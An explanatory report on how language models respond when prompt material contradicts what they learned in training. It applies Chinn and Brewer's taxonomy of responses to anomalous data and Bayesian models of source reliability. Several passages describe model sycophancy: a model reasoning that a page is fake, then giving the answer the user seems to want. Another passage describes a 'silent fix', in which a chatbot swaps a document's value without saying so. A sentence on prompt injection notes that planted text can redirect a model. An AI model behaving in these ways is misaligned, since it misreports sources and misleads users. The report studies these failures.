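# How AI systems handle in-context evidence that contradicts their trained beliefs

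## What does it mean for a prompt to contradict what a model has learned?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting billions of numbers (the model's weights, or parameters) until it predicts well. Many facts get into the weights this way. For example, a trained model can complete "The capital of Portugal is" with "Lisbon" without being given a reference.

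However, people rarely give a model only a question. They paste in reports and photographs, or connect the model to search engines and company databases. A model's context is everything it receives at the time of use: instructions, earlier conversation, documents, images, search results and the output of other software. Anthropic's specification page for one widely used model, *Claude Opus 5*, gives a limit of a million tokens, enough for several long novels. Some of the material in the context will contradict what the model learned in training.

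Suppose a model learned in training that Mara Lind directs the Nordhavn Museum. A user pastes in a document that names Tomas Reyes as the director and asks who runs the museum. The document supports a different answer from the one the model learned. People face this problem too. The psychologists Clark Chinn and William Brewer, who studied scientists and students, called evidence against a person's theory "anomalous data" and sorted reactions to it into eight kinds, from ignoring the data to changing the theory.

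### How a fact gets into the weights, and why a prompt leaves it there

Beckmann (2026), in *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, gives an idealized example of how a model completes the prompt "Michael Jordan plays". The model keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) add to the list at every layer. Patterns in the list represent properties, which researchers call features. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, while MLPs work on one token at a time. In the example, an attention head carries the "Michael" feature to the token "Jordan". An MLP combines the two into a feature for the person Michael Jordan, and the MLP's output weights connect that feature to others, such as "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls". Another attention head carries the result to the last token, and the model predicts "basketball".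 The prompt only triggers the recall of this fact, which is stored in the connection between features whether or not the prompt is about basketball.

Real models are more complicated than this. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that had to process a name like "Angela Merkel" before a model could complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". In the two models they analyzed, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most could also be retrieved through at least one other set of layers. So "Lind" is probably not stored in a single place in the weights where an engineer could replace it with "Reyes".

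A model may also have no learned belief for the prompt to contradict. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) draws on estimates that models store roughly two to four bits of knowledge per parameter. A model could easily have no usable record of a small museum's director, because its capacity is limited and little of its training text is about the museum.

Attention heads can carry "Tomas Reyes" from the pasted document to the point where the model produces its reply, which changes the prediction. Researchers call this in-context learning, which *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) describes as information in the prompt changing the model's predictions while its weights stay fixed. If the user starts a new conversation and asks about the museum again, the answer goes back to Lind. Products that appear to remember earlier conversations generally do so by saving notes and adding them to the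 next prompt.

Reading a prompt does not itself change a model's weights, and this held even in a recent experiment where the model could edit them. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model access to its own weights and the means to test changes to them. One of its edits raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on mathematics problems it had not seen before. The model wrote code that altered a second copy of the weights, while the copy processing the conversation stayed the same. An ordinary user's prompt does not give a model this access.

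### What counts as a trained belief

A document can contradict a model only where the model has a *trained belief*, meaning an answer it gives consistently, without supporting material in the prompt, because of what it learned in training. To find out whether a model has a trained belief about the Nordhavn Museum's director, one would ask it in several new conversations, with no document attached, who directs the museum, who runs it, and whether Tomas Reyes does. If the model answers "Lind" each time and rejects Reyes, it has a trained belief. If it answers "Lind" once, "Reyes" the next time and a third name after that, it has no definite belief for the pasted document to contradict.

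Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) apply a similar test in *Task Matters*. They count something as a model's belief only if the model gives the same answer across differently worded prompts and also rejects the alternatives. A single yes-or-no question would not be enough, because models tend to agree with whatever the user asserts (sycophancy). They acknowledge that their filter reduces this problem without removing it.

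Failing to check that a model knows a fact can spoil an experiment. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts that open with a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then ask about the same fact. On questions about who wrote a book, some of the smaller models almost never gave the true author, which looks as if the prompt had overridden what they had learned. But when the researchers removed the false statement and asked again, several of those models still could not name a single author, so they had no learned answer for the prompt to override.

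Some critics object to the word "belief" because models give contradictory answers when someone rephrases a problem, their stated views and their choices can diverge, and their probability estimates break the rules of probability. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, reply that people do all of these things too. They adopt interpretationism, the philosophical view that a system has a belief if assuming that it does, and that it is rational, predicts its behavior well enough. To test how well such predictions work, they asked models 16 different questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, one of which was whether to screen a patient for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from the answers to some questions and used it to predict the answers to the rest. The predictions put the cases in the right order roughly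 80 to 95 percent of the time for highly capable models, and were much less accurate for weaker ones.

This is decent evidence that the word "belief" is useful for describing strong models. It is less direct evidence for questions about museum directors, since the cases required judgment under uncertainty rather than recall of a stored fact. The definition above does not depend on how the dispute ends, because it describes a pattern of answers and makes no claim about inner experience.

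### Three kinds of conflict

*Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2024), a survey that later work often follows, separates three situations that are easy to confuse.

The museum example is a *context-memory conflict*. The context supports one answer and the model's trained belief is another.

An *inter-context conflict* is a disagreement between parts of the context. It often arises with retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. A search on the Nordhavn Museum might turn up a press release that names Reyes and an old brochure that names Lind. The two would contradict each other even if the model had never come across the museum.

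In an *intra-memory conflict*, the inconsistency comes from the model's weights alone. For example, a model might answer "Lind" to a question in English and give another name in Norwegian, or change its answer when the user rewords the question. Xu and colleagues attribute these conflicts mainly to contradictions and errors in the training text, along with randomness in how models pick words and side effects of attempts to edit stored facts.

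*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) points out that additional context gives some control over a context-memory conflict. A user can add a second source, or an instruction about which source to trust. The user doesn't have this control when a model contradicts itself with an empty prompt.

Context-memory conflicts are rarer than the research literature might suggest, according to Augenstein (2025) in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*. Most experiments create their conflicts artificially, often by swapping a name in a passage. When Augenstein's group collected real evidence for checking claims, few of the documents contradicted what the models had learned. This is a reason for caution about the experiments, but the conflicts still matter. A document that contradicts what a model has learned could correct or mislead it, whereas one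 that supports what it has learned seldom changes the answer.

### Where the contradiction comes from

The most ordinary reason a prompt contradicts what a model has learned is that the world has changed since the model was trained. Every model has a *training cutoff*, a date after which its training data contain little or nothing. This date is not sharp, and Anthropic's *Models overview* lists two dates for each model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on data through July 2025, but its knowledge is most reliable only through January of that year. Models also stay in service long after the cutoff. Claude Opus 5 has training data up to May 2026, and Anthropic does not plan to retire it before July 2027, when even its newest training data will be at least fourteen months old. Fouilhé and colleagues give a real example from men's football, in which Argentina were world champions from 2022 until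 Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model with a cutoff in May 2026 will keep naming Argentina as champions until something in its context corrects it.

Augenstein distinguishes static facts, which never change, from temporal facts, which do, and disputable facts, which depend on the point of view. Who directs a museum is a temporal fact, so a document that names a new director should not be very surprising.

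Other contradictions have nothing to do with dates. The model may have learned an error from its training text, or the document in the prompt may contain an honest mistake. The document may also be a novel, or the user may be supposing something for the sake of argument. Sometimes the contradicting text has been planted. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides text in a web page or file, expecting a model to process it and act on it.

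| Cause | In the museum example | Actual director |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed after the cutoff | Lind retired and Reyes took over | Reyes |
| The model learned an error | Lind was only ever the deputy | Reyes |
| The document is mistaken | A reporter mixed up two museums | Lind |
| The document is fiction or a hypothesis | Reyes runs the museum in a crime novel | Lind |
| Someone planted the document | An impostor altered a web page | Lind |

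The sentence "Tomas Reyes directs the Nordhavn Museum" could appear word for word in every row, so identifying the row that applies requires knowing the date, the source, the kind of text and something about what the user wants.

Xu and colleagues list only two causes of context-memory conflict, outdated memory and misinformation. They note that the context is presumably right when the memory is outdated and wrong when the document is misinformation, and they fault existing remedies for treating the two alike. Their list leaves out fiction and hypothesis, where the text is false of the real world but nobody is misinformed. They also classify learned errors as intra-memory conflict, but a model can hold an error consistently if most of its training text made the same mistake.

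### Reporting a document and believing it

Asking what a document says can look the same as asking what is true, especially when a user pastes in a page and just asks who directs the museum. If the user wants to know what the document says, the answer is Reyes in every row of the table, including the novel and the forgery. Following the context is correct in that case, and a model that answered "Lind" would have misreported the page. The true answer changes from row to row, and finding it takes judgment.

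Models can tell the requests apart when the instructions are explicit. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave five models 100 questions, each with a one-sentence false document. When told to use only the document, all five gave the false answer every time, as instructed. When told to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors, they gave it in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model. The warning about errors probably explains part of the drop. Asking a model to use its own knowledge also differs from asking it what is true. If a museum changed directors after the model's training cutoff, the model's own knowledge is out of date.

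When Sun and colleagues asked models to copy a sentence out of a passage, a conflict with the model's beliefs made little difference. When the models had to answer questions from the passage alone, every model did worse if the passage contradicted its beliefs. GPT-5.2 showed the widest gap, scoring about 31 points lower on passages that contradicted its beliefs implausibly than on passages that agreed with them. One of the implausible passages attributed the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party. Jeripity Venkata's false sentences mostly gave a believable wrong name, which may be why his models had no trouble reporting them.

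The same confusion occurs when a model has to report a person's opinion. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* summarizes a study in which James Zou and colleagues put 13,000 questions to 24 models. Models released since May 2024 were on average 34.3 percent less likely to acknowledge a false belief that users stated in the first person ("I believe that...") than a true one. They corrected the user on the facts instead, although the question was about what the user believed.

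On the question of truth, Xu and colleagues say models should not blindly favor either the context or their memory. They cite researchers who want models to give both answers and let the user decide. In the museum case, the model would reply that the document names Tomas Reyes, that its training data, which end in May 2026, pointed to Mara Lind, and that someone new may have taken the post since then.

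## What are the eight responses to anomalous data, and can a language model show them?

A model given the page about Tomas Reyes could reply with both names, answer "Lind" without mentioning the page, call the page a forgery, or conclude that Reyes must be Lind's deputy. Chinn and Brewer's list of reactions includes all four.

Chinn and Brewer proposed seven responses in *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data* (1992) and described them more fully in a review article, *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (1993). A later test, *An Empirical Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science* (1998), generally supported the seven and led them to add an eighth, professed uncertainty.

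### The eight responses

A person who *ignores* anomalous data neither accepts them nor explains them away. In 1980 Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported that the clay marking the end of the Cretaceous period, when the dinosaurs died out, contained unusually large amounts of iridium, a metal found in meteors. They concluded that a meteor or comet had caused the extinctions. Alvarez later attended a conference where paleontologists discussed mass extinctions, and nobody mentioned iridium. A model that ignores the museum page answers "Mara Lind" as if the user had pasted in nothing.

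Someone who *rejects* the data doesn't accept them either, but gives a reason, which may be a detailed critique or just a vague sense that the experiment went wrong. Common reasons are a flaw in the method, chance and fraud. Robert Millikan and Felix Ehrenhaft, who disagreed about whether electric charge comes in a smallest unit, rejected each other's measurements because of the methods. Ehrenhaft thought Millikan had improperly discarded results that didn't suit him, and Millikan replied that Ehrenhaft was mixing bad data with good. A model rejects the museum page if it replies that the writer probably confused two museums, or that the page looks fake.

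*Professed uncertainty* means declining to decide whether the data are valid. The physicist Richard Muller described something close to it when he wrote that a skeptic who can't find an outright mistake can still say, "I'm not convinced." Chinn and Brewer quoted this in 1993 as a form of rejection because they had no other category for it then. But being unconvinced by a result is different from thinking it is wrong. In the museum example, the model would reply that it can't tell whether the page is reliable.

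*Exclusion* means setting the data aside as outside the theory's scope. Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a fluid, lacked an explanation for most of the nineteenth century. Scientists treated it at various times as a problem for biology, chemistry, electricity or heat theory, so a theorist in any of these fields could say it belonged to another. A model excludes the page if it treats the page as describing another museum with a similar name, or a museum in a novel.

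People who hold data in *abeyance* accept that the data are valid and that their theory should explain them, but put off the explanation. Astronomers in the late 1800s knew that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's mechanics, but they kept the theory and assumed it would eventually explain the orbit. One of Chinn and Brewer's participants, an undergraduate who had taken five physics courses, responded to the paradoxes of quantum mechanics by writing, "I'll tell you in 20 years." A model gives the equivalent response when it replies that the page looks genuine and that it can't explain the name Reyes, but that it will stay with Lind for now.

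In *reinterpretation*, the person accepts the data but explains them in a way that leaves the theory unchanged. Some scientists agreed that the Cretaceous clay was rich in iridium but argued that the metal had seeped down from the limestone above, so no meteor was needed to explain it. A model could accept that Reyes "directs" the museum but take this to mean that he manages its daily business under Lind.

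*Peripheral change* goes a little further, because some part of the theory has to change. One of Galileo's opponents believed that the moon was a perfect sphere. After looking through the telescope, he conceded that it had mountains but added a new assumption to save his belief, declaring that a perfectly transparent crystal sphere enclosed them. The model would make a peripheral change if it dropped an assumption that the museum has a single director and answered that Reyes has joined Lind as co-director.

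Finally, *theory change* means giving up a core belief. Eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials released a substance called phlogiston. After more than a decade of experiments, many of which this theory could not explain, almost all of them switched to Antoine Lavoisier's oxygen theory. The model shows theory change if it answers "Tomas Reyes" and treats Lind as the former director.

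### Three questions that separate them

Chinn and Brewer say that anyone who meets anomalous data has to decide, in any order, whether the data are valid, whether they can be explained, and whether the theory needs to change. For a simple fact like who directs the museum, explaining the data means saying why the page names Reyes.

| Response | Accepts the data as valid? | Explains the data? | Changes the belief? |
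|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring | No | No | No |
| Rejection | No | Yes | No |
| Professed uncertainty | Undecided | No | No |
| Exclusion | Yes, or undecided | No | No |
| Abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No |
| Reinterpretation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Peripheral change | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Theory change | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In the rejection row, "yes" means that the person can explain why the data are wrong. Chinn and Brewer made their table before they added professed uncertainty, so the row for it here is based on its definition. With this row added, someone who excludes data without judging their validity gives the same three answers as someone who professes uncertainty. A fourth question, whether the theory should have to account for the data at all, would separate them. Someone who excludes the data would say no, while someone who professes uncertainty may well think the data would matter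 if they were sound.

Peripheral change can also look like exclusion, because Chinn and Brewer count narrowing a theory's domain as a peripheral change. The difference is whether the theory covered the data beforehand. That may be hard to determine for a person, and harder for a model that has never stated the limits of its belief.

### What happened when students read contradictory evidence

Chinn and Brewer first tried out the taxonomy on 54 undergraduates in 1992. All of them read about the theory that a meteor impact caused the Cretaceous extinctions. Half read a five-page text with a broad range of evidence, including a crater of the right size and age. The experimenters expected this text to entrench belief in the theory. The other half read only about the iridium evidence. Everyone then received two pieces of evidence against the theory. In one, a scientist extrapolated from a small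 laboratory model that an impact would have blocked all sunlight for 18 months and killed everything on Earth. The scientist argued that no meteor could have struck, since life survived. Between the two pieces of evidence, the students read about a rival theory that volcanoes caused the extinctions.

Entrenchment clearly affected what the students believed at the end. On a scale from 0 to 10, those who had read the longer text rated the meteor theory 7.2 and the volcano theory 4.3. Those who had read only about the iridium rated the volcano theory higher, at 6.1 compared with 4.5 for the meteor theory.

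Entrenchment affected the type of response less than Chinn and Brewer had expected. Rejection was the most common response in both groups, at 57 percent with the entrenched theory and 54 percent without. Theory change made up 23 percent of responses in the entrenched group and 39 percent in the other, while reinterpretation made up 13 percent and 4 percent, respectively. Abeyance was rare, and nobody excluded the data. There were only 93 responses, so even the gap in theory change could be partly chance.

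Nobody in either group ignored the data, but the experiment made ignoring it nearly impossible because the students had to rate each piece of evidence and explain their rating in writing. Someone reading at home can skim past an inconvenient paragraph, so this result is weak evidence about how often people ignore data elsewhere.

The experimenters had also hidden background information in some of the texts that could have helped students defend their theory, such as a warning that small laboratory models of global events are unreliable. Only two students used this kind of information to reject the evidence. Most relied on what they already knew. One objected that the Earth is too big and too different for "some small rock in a laboratory" to represent it, and another pointed out that some organisms can live without light.

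In a follow-up experiment, described in *Factors that Influence How People Respond to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1993) gave 64 undergraduates a text about the meteor theory. They told some of the students about the volcano theory before showing them data that contradicted the meteor theory. They also varied the strength of the data. In one weak version, two scientists had examined the clay at a single site and concluded that it took 10,000 years to form, far too long for an impact. In the strong version, many scientists around the world had reached this conclusion by two independent methods.

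Neither change had the expected effect. Belief in the meteor theory fell by 0.97 points among students who knew of an alternative and by 0.72 among those who did not, but the difference was not statistically reliable. Students found the strong and weak data about equally believable. Of the 16 who rejected the strong data, 7 criticized one of the two methods and ignored the other. Chinn and Brewer suggest that lacking an alternative may matter only to people who badly need a theory, and most undergraduates have little need for one about the Cretaceous.

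The theory a student already favored did matter. Only 4 of the 32 students who believed strongly in the meteor theory accepted the contradictory data, meaning that they found the data both valid and inconsistent with the theory. Of the 10 who preferred the volcano theory, 6 accepted the data. The students chose their own theories, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

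A third experiment dealt with that problem by assigning the theories. In *The Theory-Ladenness of Data*, Brewer and Chinn (1994) had 48 undergraduates read a case for either warm-blooded or cold-blooded dinosaurs, while 24 others read neither. Everyone then rated how believable a piece of evidence was. The same evidence scored 8.0 out of 10 when it agreed with the theory the student had just read, 6.0 when it disagreed, and 7.8 among students who had read neither case. Agreement barely raised the rating, but disagreement lowered it, even though the students had no stake in dinosaurs and had read a text of only about 1,400 words.

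Chinn and Brewer think that scientists respond in the same basic ways as students, but they have less evidence for scientists. In *Scientists' Responses to Anomalous Data*, Brewer and Chinn (1994) acknowledge that much of the psychological research uses undergraduates and children. The historical cases show that scientists have responded in these ways at least once, but not how often, because Chinn and Brewer picked the cases as illustrations. Trickett, Trafton and Schunn, who review later research, call the historical findings mixed. Some famous scientists made a habit of pursuing surprising results.

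### Eight factors, and what they could be for a model

Chinn and Brewer also proposed eight factors that influence which response a person gives. Three concern the person's current beliefs, two the alternative theory and three the data. The right-hand column below lists a possible counterpart for each in a language model.

| Factor | For a person | For a model |
|---|---|---|
| Entrenchment | How much evidence and how many other beliefs support the theory | How often the training text repeated the fact, and how many other learned facts depend on it |
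| Epistemological commitments | Views about what counts as knowledge and how to judge a theory | Habits from training, and instructions such as "prefer official sources" |
| Background knowledge | Other knowledge that bears on the data | Everything else the model learned, such as how often museums change directors |
| Availability of a plausible alternative | Whether there is another believable theory | Whether the page names a successor or only denies that Lind is the director |
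| Quality of the alternative | How much it explains, and how accurately | Whether the new answer also explains why older pages name Lind |
| Credibility of the data | The source's reputation, the methods used, replication | Signs of reliability in the text, such as an author, a date or a web address |
| Ambiguity of the data | How easily the data fit either theory | Whether the page has "director" or a vaguer word, such as "head" |
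| Multiple lines of evidence | Whether separate studies rule out the objections | Whether several independent documents name Reyes |

Some evidence suggests that entrenchment also affects language models. The University of Arizona's *Study: Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports that all seven models in an experiment were more susceptible to misinformation on obscure topics. This suggests more training text on a subject makes a model harder to mislead. If so, a page about a little-known museum should change a model's answer more easily than a page about the Louvre.

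However, frequency is only part of what Chinn and Brewer mean by entrenchment. They point out that a person can understand Marxist economics in detail without believing any of it. Similarly, a model may have been trained on a lot of text about astrology and still not answer questions as an astrologer would. A belief is entrenched when other beliefs depend on it, and counting mentions in the training data doesn't measure that.

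Background knowledge can lead a model to accept or reject evidence that contradicts its beliefs. If a model has learned that museums change directors, it can easily accept a new director's name. If it has learned that people plant false web pages, it has a reason to reject the name. Chinn and Brewer describe an experiment on capital punishment in which people became less sure of their position after reading a study that contradicted it. After reading a critique of the study's methods, they became more convinced of their position than they had been at the start. More capable models know more about why sources can be unreliable, so they should be better at finding objections, both sound and unsound.

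Credibility may transfer less well to language models, because a person can ask colleagues about an author or watch an experiment, while a model without search tools has only the text and its training. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) reports that a language model's confidence did not reflect the unreliability of some of the evidence it received, although the evidence still influenced its answers. Models have improved since then, so the finding is a reason to test current models for sensitivity to credibility, not to assume they lack it.

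The longer 1993 review lists ten factors. It separates beliefs about the basic categories of things, such as whether heat is a substance, from other entrenched beliefs. It also adds deep processing. People think harder about contradictory information, and are more likely to be persuaded by good arguments, when they expect to justify their views to others. The closest equivalent for a model is probably writing out its reasoning before it answers, though this may not have the same effect.

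### Does the taxonomy fit language models?

In 1992, AI systems in general could not have shown all eight responses. Chinn and Brewer observed that the discovery programs of the time usually treated anomalous data as correct, so the theory always had to change. This design allowed only two of the eight responses, peripheral change and theory change. A language model doesn't have to treat the data as correct, and it can write any of the replies in the museum example.

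Searches up to December 2026 found no published work that applies Chinn and Brewer's taxonomy to language models. The mapping here is therefore this report's own, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Two works resemble parts of it.

*Epistemology of Language Models* (2024) gave models observations that contradict general knowledge, such as magnetic cardboard. Llama 2 models often kept the general claim and replied that the observation came from special conditions or did not generalize. This response falls somewhere between exclusion and peripheral change. Phi-2 and the GPT models tended to treat the question as a logic puzzle and gave up the claim. The models had difficulty denying the observation. These models are now old, but their responses vary as we would expect if the taxonomy applies.

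Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, developed a set of codes for how chatbots evaluate laboratory results that contain a deliberate error. A chatbot may flag the error, build its analysis around it, explain it away or endorse the result. In a small pilot, ChatGPT caught three of five errors when asked for a routine evaluation. It caught the other two after the user mentioned that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong.

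One of Lavinda's codes, the *silent fix*, has no counterpart among the eight responses. The chatbot replaces an impossible value with a normal one and doesn't mention it. A model asked to summarize the museum page could do the same by writing "Mara Lind" where the page has "Tomas Reyes". The user would then think the page supports the model's belief. This is worse than ignoring the evidence, because it leaves a false record of it.

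The taxonomy also runs into trouble in places where models differ from people.

**A model's answer can contradict its reasoning.** Many models write out reasoning before they reply. A model might reason that the page is probably fake and then answer "Reyes" because the user seems to want that. We would classify this as theory change based on the answer but as rejection based on the reasoning. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), which examines how models give in to users' mistaken opinions, has a category for reasoning that supports one answer, or none, before the model abruptly switches to the wrong one. People can also comply without believing. Chinn and Brewer describe students who understood texts on relativity and quantum mechanics well enough to answer new questions about them, but still did not believe them. A model, however, may be instructed to comply, and if the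 user tells it to answer only from the document, answering "Reyes" is not evidence of what it believes.

**Models may commonly combine responses in ways that are implausible for people.** Chinn and Brewer left certain rows out of their table because they thought no person would behave that way. For example, they thought nobody would dismiss data as invalid and change their theory anyway, which the model in the last paragraph appears to do. They also thought nobody would change a theory without explaining the data, since explaining the data is the reason to change it. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) suggests that models do something like this. After anomalous examples, 14 models changed their predictions, but by much less than ideal learners would. An ideal learner that has worked out the new rule also changes its predictions sharply at the edge of the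 region where the rule applies. The models' predictions had no such step, so they apparently responded to the old pattern's failures without working out the rule that would explain them.

**Ignoring is harder to define.** A model can't skip a paragraph as a person can, because its software processes every token of the prompt. Ignoring therefore has to mean that the evidence leaves no trace in the model's reasoning or answer. By a similar standard, it is common. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, analyzed records of AI agents working on scientific problems and found that in 68 percent of them the agent gathered a result and went on without using it. Chinn and Brewer's experiment found no cases of ignoring, but the agents did not have to comment on every result, and the 68 percent figure covers all unused evidence,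 whether or not it contradicted anything.

**A model's change of belief may last only as long as the conversation.** The chemists who gave up phlogiston for oxygen kept their new belief, but a model goes back to "Lind" in the next conversation because reading the page didn't change its weights. Theory change in a model is therefore better understood as a change in what it will say and infer for the rest of the conversation.

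**A model has no reputation to defend.** Some of the entrenchment that Chinn and Brewer describe is social. Scientists attribute their colleagues' commitment to a theory partly to rivalry, emotional involvement and fear of losing grants. A model has no career or grants to protect, and the main social pressure on it is probably towards giving up its beliefs, since models tend to agree with what users assert. The taxonomy was built around stubborn people, so it may not adequately cover models that give in too easily.

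Testing models on the historical cases is also difficult because the cases appear in their training data. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) asked a 20-billion-parameter model to pick out which of two explanations was the reinterpretation in five episodes, three historical and two invented. The model was right 87 percent of the time when it saw the real names. With the names replaced and the statistics kept, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, about chance. The test covered one modest model with 60 trials per condition, but the result is a good reason to use an invented museum instead of Galileo's moon.

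### No response is always the right one

Chinn and Brewer do not treat theory change as the goal, and they write that discrediting anomalous data is frequently more rational than changing theories. A physics student should not abandon the laws of thermodynamics because a newspaper reports a perpetual motion machine. Muller estimated that a scientist who dismisses every claim of a great new discovery will be right 95 percent of the time. Theory change can still look like the goal because Chinn and Brewer wrote partly for teachers who wanted students to give up mistaken theories, and they call every response short of theory change "theory-preserving".

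An assumption that seems like an excuse can turn out to be true. If the Earth travels around the sun, the stars should appear to shift over the year, and early astronomers could find no shift. Copernicus responded with a peripheral change, assuming that the stars were extremely far away. At the time this looked like an invention to save his theory, but he was right about the distance.

People can reasonably ask for openness about the response. *I defy the data*, a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that scientists should be able to defy a result openly and keep their theory, and that any experiment worth defying should be a high priority for replication. Otherwise they dismiss the result quietly, by casting doubt on the researchers, and nobody checks it. Likewise, in the museum example, the user has something to look up if the model replies, "This page names Reyes, but I think it is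 mistaken," rather than just "Lind."

Theory change can also be a mistake. In 1912, a forged skull found in a gravel pit at Piltdown, England, appeared to belong to an early human ancestor. Several scientists reinterpreted it as a human skull that had ended up beside an ape's jaw by chance. The hoaxer then planted pieces of a second skull at another site. The scientists thought such a coincidence was unlikely to happen twice, so they accepted the fossil as genuine. It took 40 years to expose the fraud. Someone who plants Reyes's name on two websites instead of one exploits the same sensible assumption that separate sources rarely make the same mistake by accident.

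## When should contradicting evidence change a belief?

The scientists who accepted the Piltdown skull reasoned sensibly and were still wrong. A model that reads one or two pages about Tomas Reyes faces the same kind of judgment. The right answer depends on how often the model's memory is correct and how often pages like these are correct. Bayes' rule combines the two. For each possible director, it multiplies the probability that this person held the job, as estimated before reading the pages, by the probability that the pages would name Reyes if this person did hold it. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives that person's new probability.

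### A source that either knows or guesses

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proposed a simple model of a source whose reliability is uncertain. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2020) describes its two assumptions, that a reliable source always reports the truth and that an unreliable one reports at random. The reader doesn't know which kind of source it is and has only a probability that it is reliable. The randomness represents the reader's ignorance of how an unreliable source arrives at its reports.

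In the original model a claim is either true or false, but the museum example needs a version with several possible names. Suppose *n* people could be the director. The source is reliable with probability *r*, and otherwise it gives one of the *n* names at random.

- If Reyes is the director, the page names him with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*. The second term covers lucky guesses.
- If Reyes is not the director, the page names him with probability (1 − *r*)/*n*.

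With ten candidates and *r* = 0.8, the page has an 82 percent chance of naming Reyes if he has the job and a 2 percent chance if he doesn't, so it is 41 times as likely to name him in the first case.

Now suppose that 95 of every 100 beliefs the model holds as firmly as its belief in Lind are true, so Lind's starting probability is 95 percent. The remaining 5 percent is split equally among the other nine people, so Reyes starts at about 0.56 percent.

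| Director | Before the page | Chance that the page names Reyes | Product | After the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara Lind | 95% | 2% | 1.90% | 77.7% |
| Tomas Reyes | 0.56% | 82% | 0.46% | 18.6% |
| The other eight together | 4.44% | 2% | 0.09% | 3.6% |

One page raises the probability that Reyes is the director to about 19 percent. It also lowers trust in the source from 80 percent to about 18 percent, because the products add up to 2.44 percent and only 0.44 of this comes from the case in which the source is reliable and Reyes is the director. Merdes and colleagues describe both effects in a reader who sees an acquaintance claim on social media that vaccines cause autism. The reader should trust the acquaintance a little less and, at least if the acquaintance had seemed very reliable, believe the claim slightly more than before. Experiments they cite suggest that people do something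 like this in simple cases.

Of the eight responses, these figures support rejection, because Lind is still four times as likely as Reyes and the best explanation of the page is that it's wrong. They don't support ignoring the page, because it has made Reyes more than thirty times as likely as he was before. Models often miss the figures an ideal reasoner would reach, but we can judge models against those figures.

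Comparing the accuracy of the source and the model's memory leads to the same conclusion more quickly. The source names the right person 82 percent of the time, including lucky guesses, and the memory is right 95 percent of the time. If the errors of both are spread evenly across the wrong names, the model should trust the more accurate of the two, which here is its memory. The two would be equally credible only if the memory were also right 82 percent of the time.

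### Old memories and second pages

Museum directors leave, so a model's memory of who holds the job becomes less reliable with time. Suppose one director in eight leaves each year. A belief that deserved 95 percent confidence when the training data ended will deserve less than 82 percent after about thirteen months, which is not long for a model to be in use, and about 60 percent after three and a half years.

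If the model should be only 60 percent confident in its memory, one page makes Reyes about 66 percent likely and Lind 22 percent likely. Trust in the source also falls less than in the first case, from 80 percent to 64 percent. Theory change is now the right response, though the model should still mention Lind and the age of its information. The page is the same in both cases, so a model that treats "who directs the museum?" like "who founded the museum?" will resist too much on the first question, even if it gets the second right.

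In the example where the model's memory had a 95 percent chance of being right, one page was not enough to change the answer, but a second can be. If the second page also names Reyes, and its author is equally reliable and found out about the director separately, the odds on Reyes again rise by a factor of 41. His probability goes from 19 percent to about 90 percent and Lind's falls to 9 percent, so the model should change its answer. Trust in the first page, which had dropped from 80 percent to 18 percent because the page reported something unlikely, recovers to 88 percent because the second page makes that report more believable. Madsen, who compared people's judgments with Bovens and Hartmann's model, describes this as a U-shaped path.

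The effect is stronger when the name is more surprising. With a hundred candidates instead of ten, the probability that it is Reyes starts at about 0.05 percent, but two independent pages naming him raise it to almost 99 percent, because two people guessing would rarely pick the same name. Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Testimony*, call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning.

The fall in trust after the first page is worrying if Reyes really is the director, because the model has then lowered its trust in an honest source for being right. It may give that source too little weight on the next question and so leave its other mistakes uncorrected. Merdes and colleagues simulated Bovens and Hartmann's model alongside a rival, and concluded that neither solves the basic problem of learning whom to trust from testimony that may be unreliable. The practical remedy is to judge a source partly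 on questions that the model can settle in some other way.

### When the source has a favorite answer

In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticizes the assumption that unreliable sources report at random. Real mistakes usually favor particular wrong answers. For example, an outdated page names the previous director, a careless reporter may name the deputy as director, and someone who forges a page chooses the name in advance.

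Erik Olsson's rival model, which Merdes and colleagues examined, allows for sources that systematically lie. A reader who knows that a source lies can learn from it by believing the opposite of what it says. But a reader who starts with the wrong beliefs can mistake an honest source for a liar, and then treat its reports as evidence against the claims they support.

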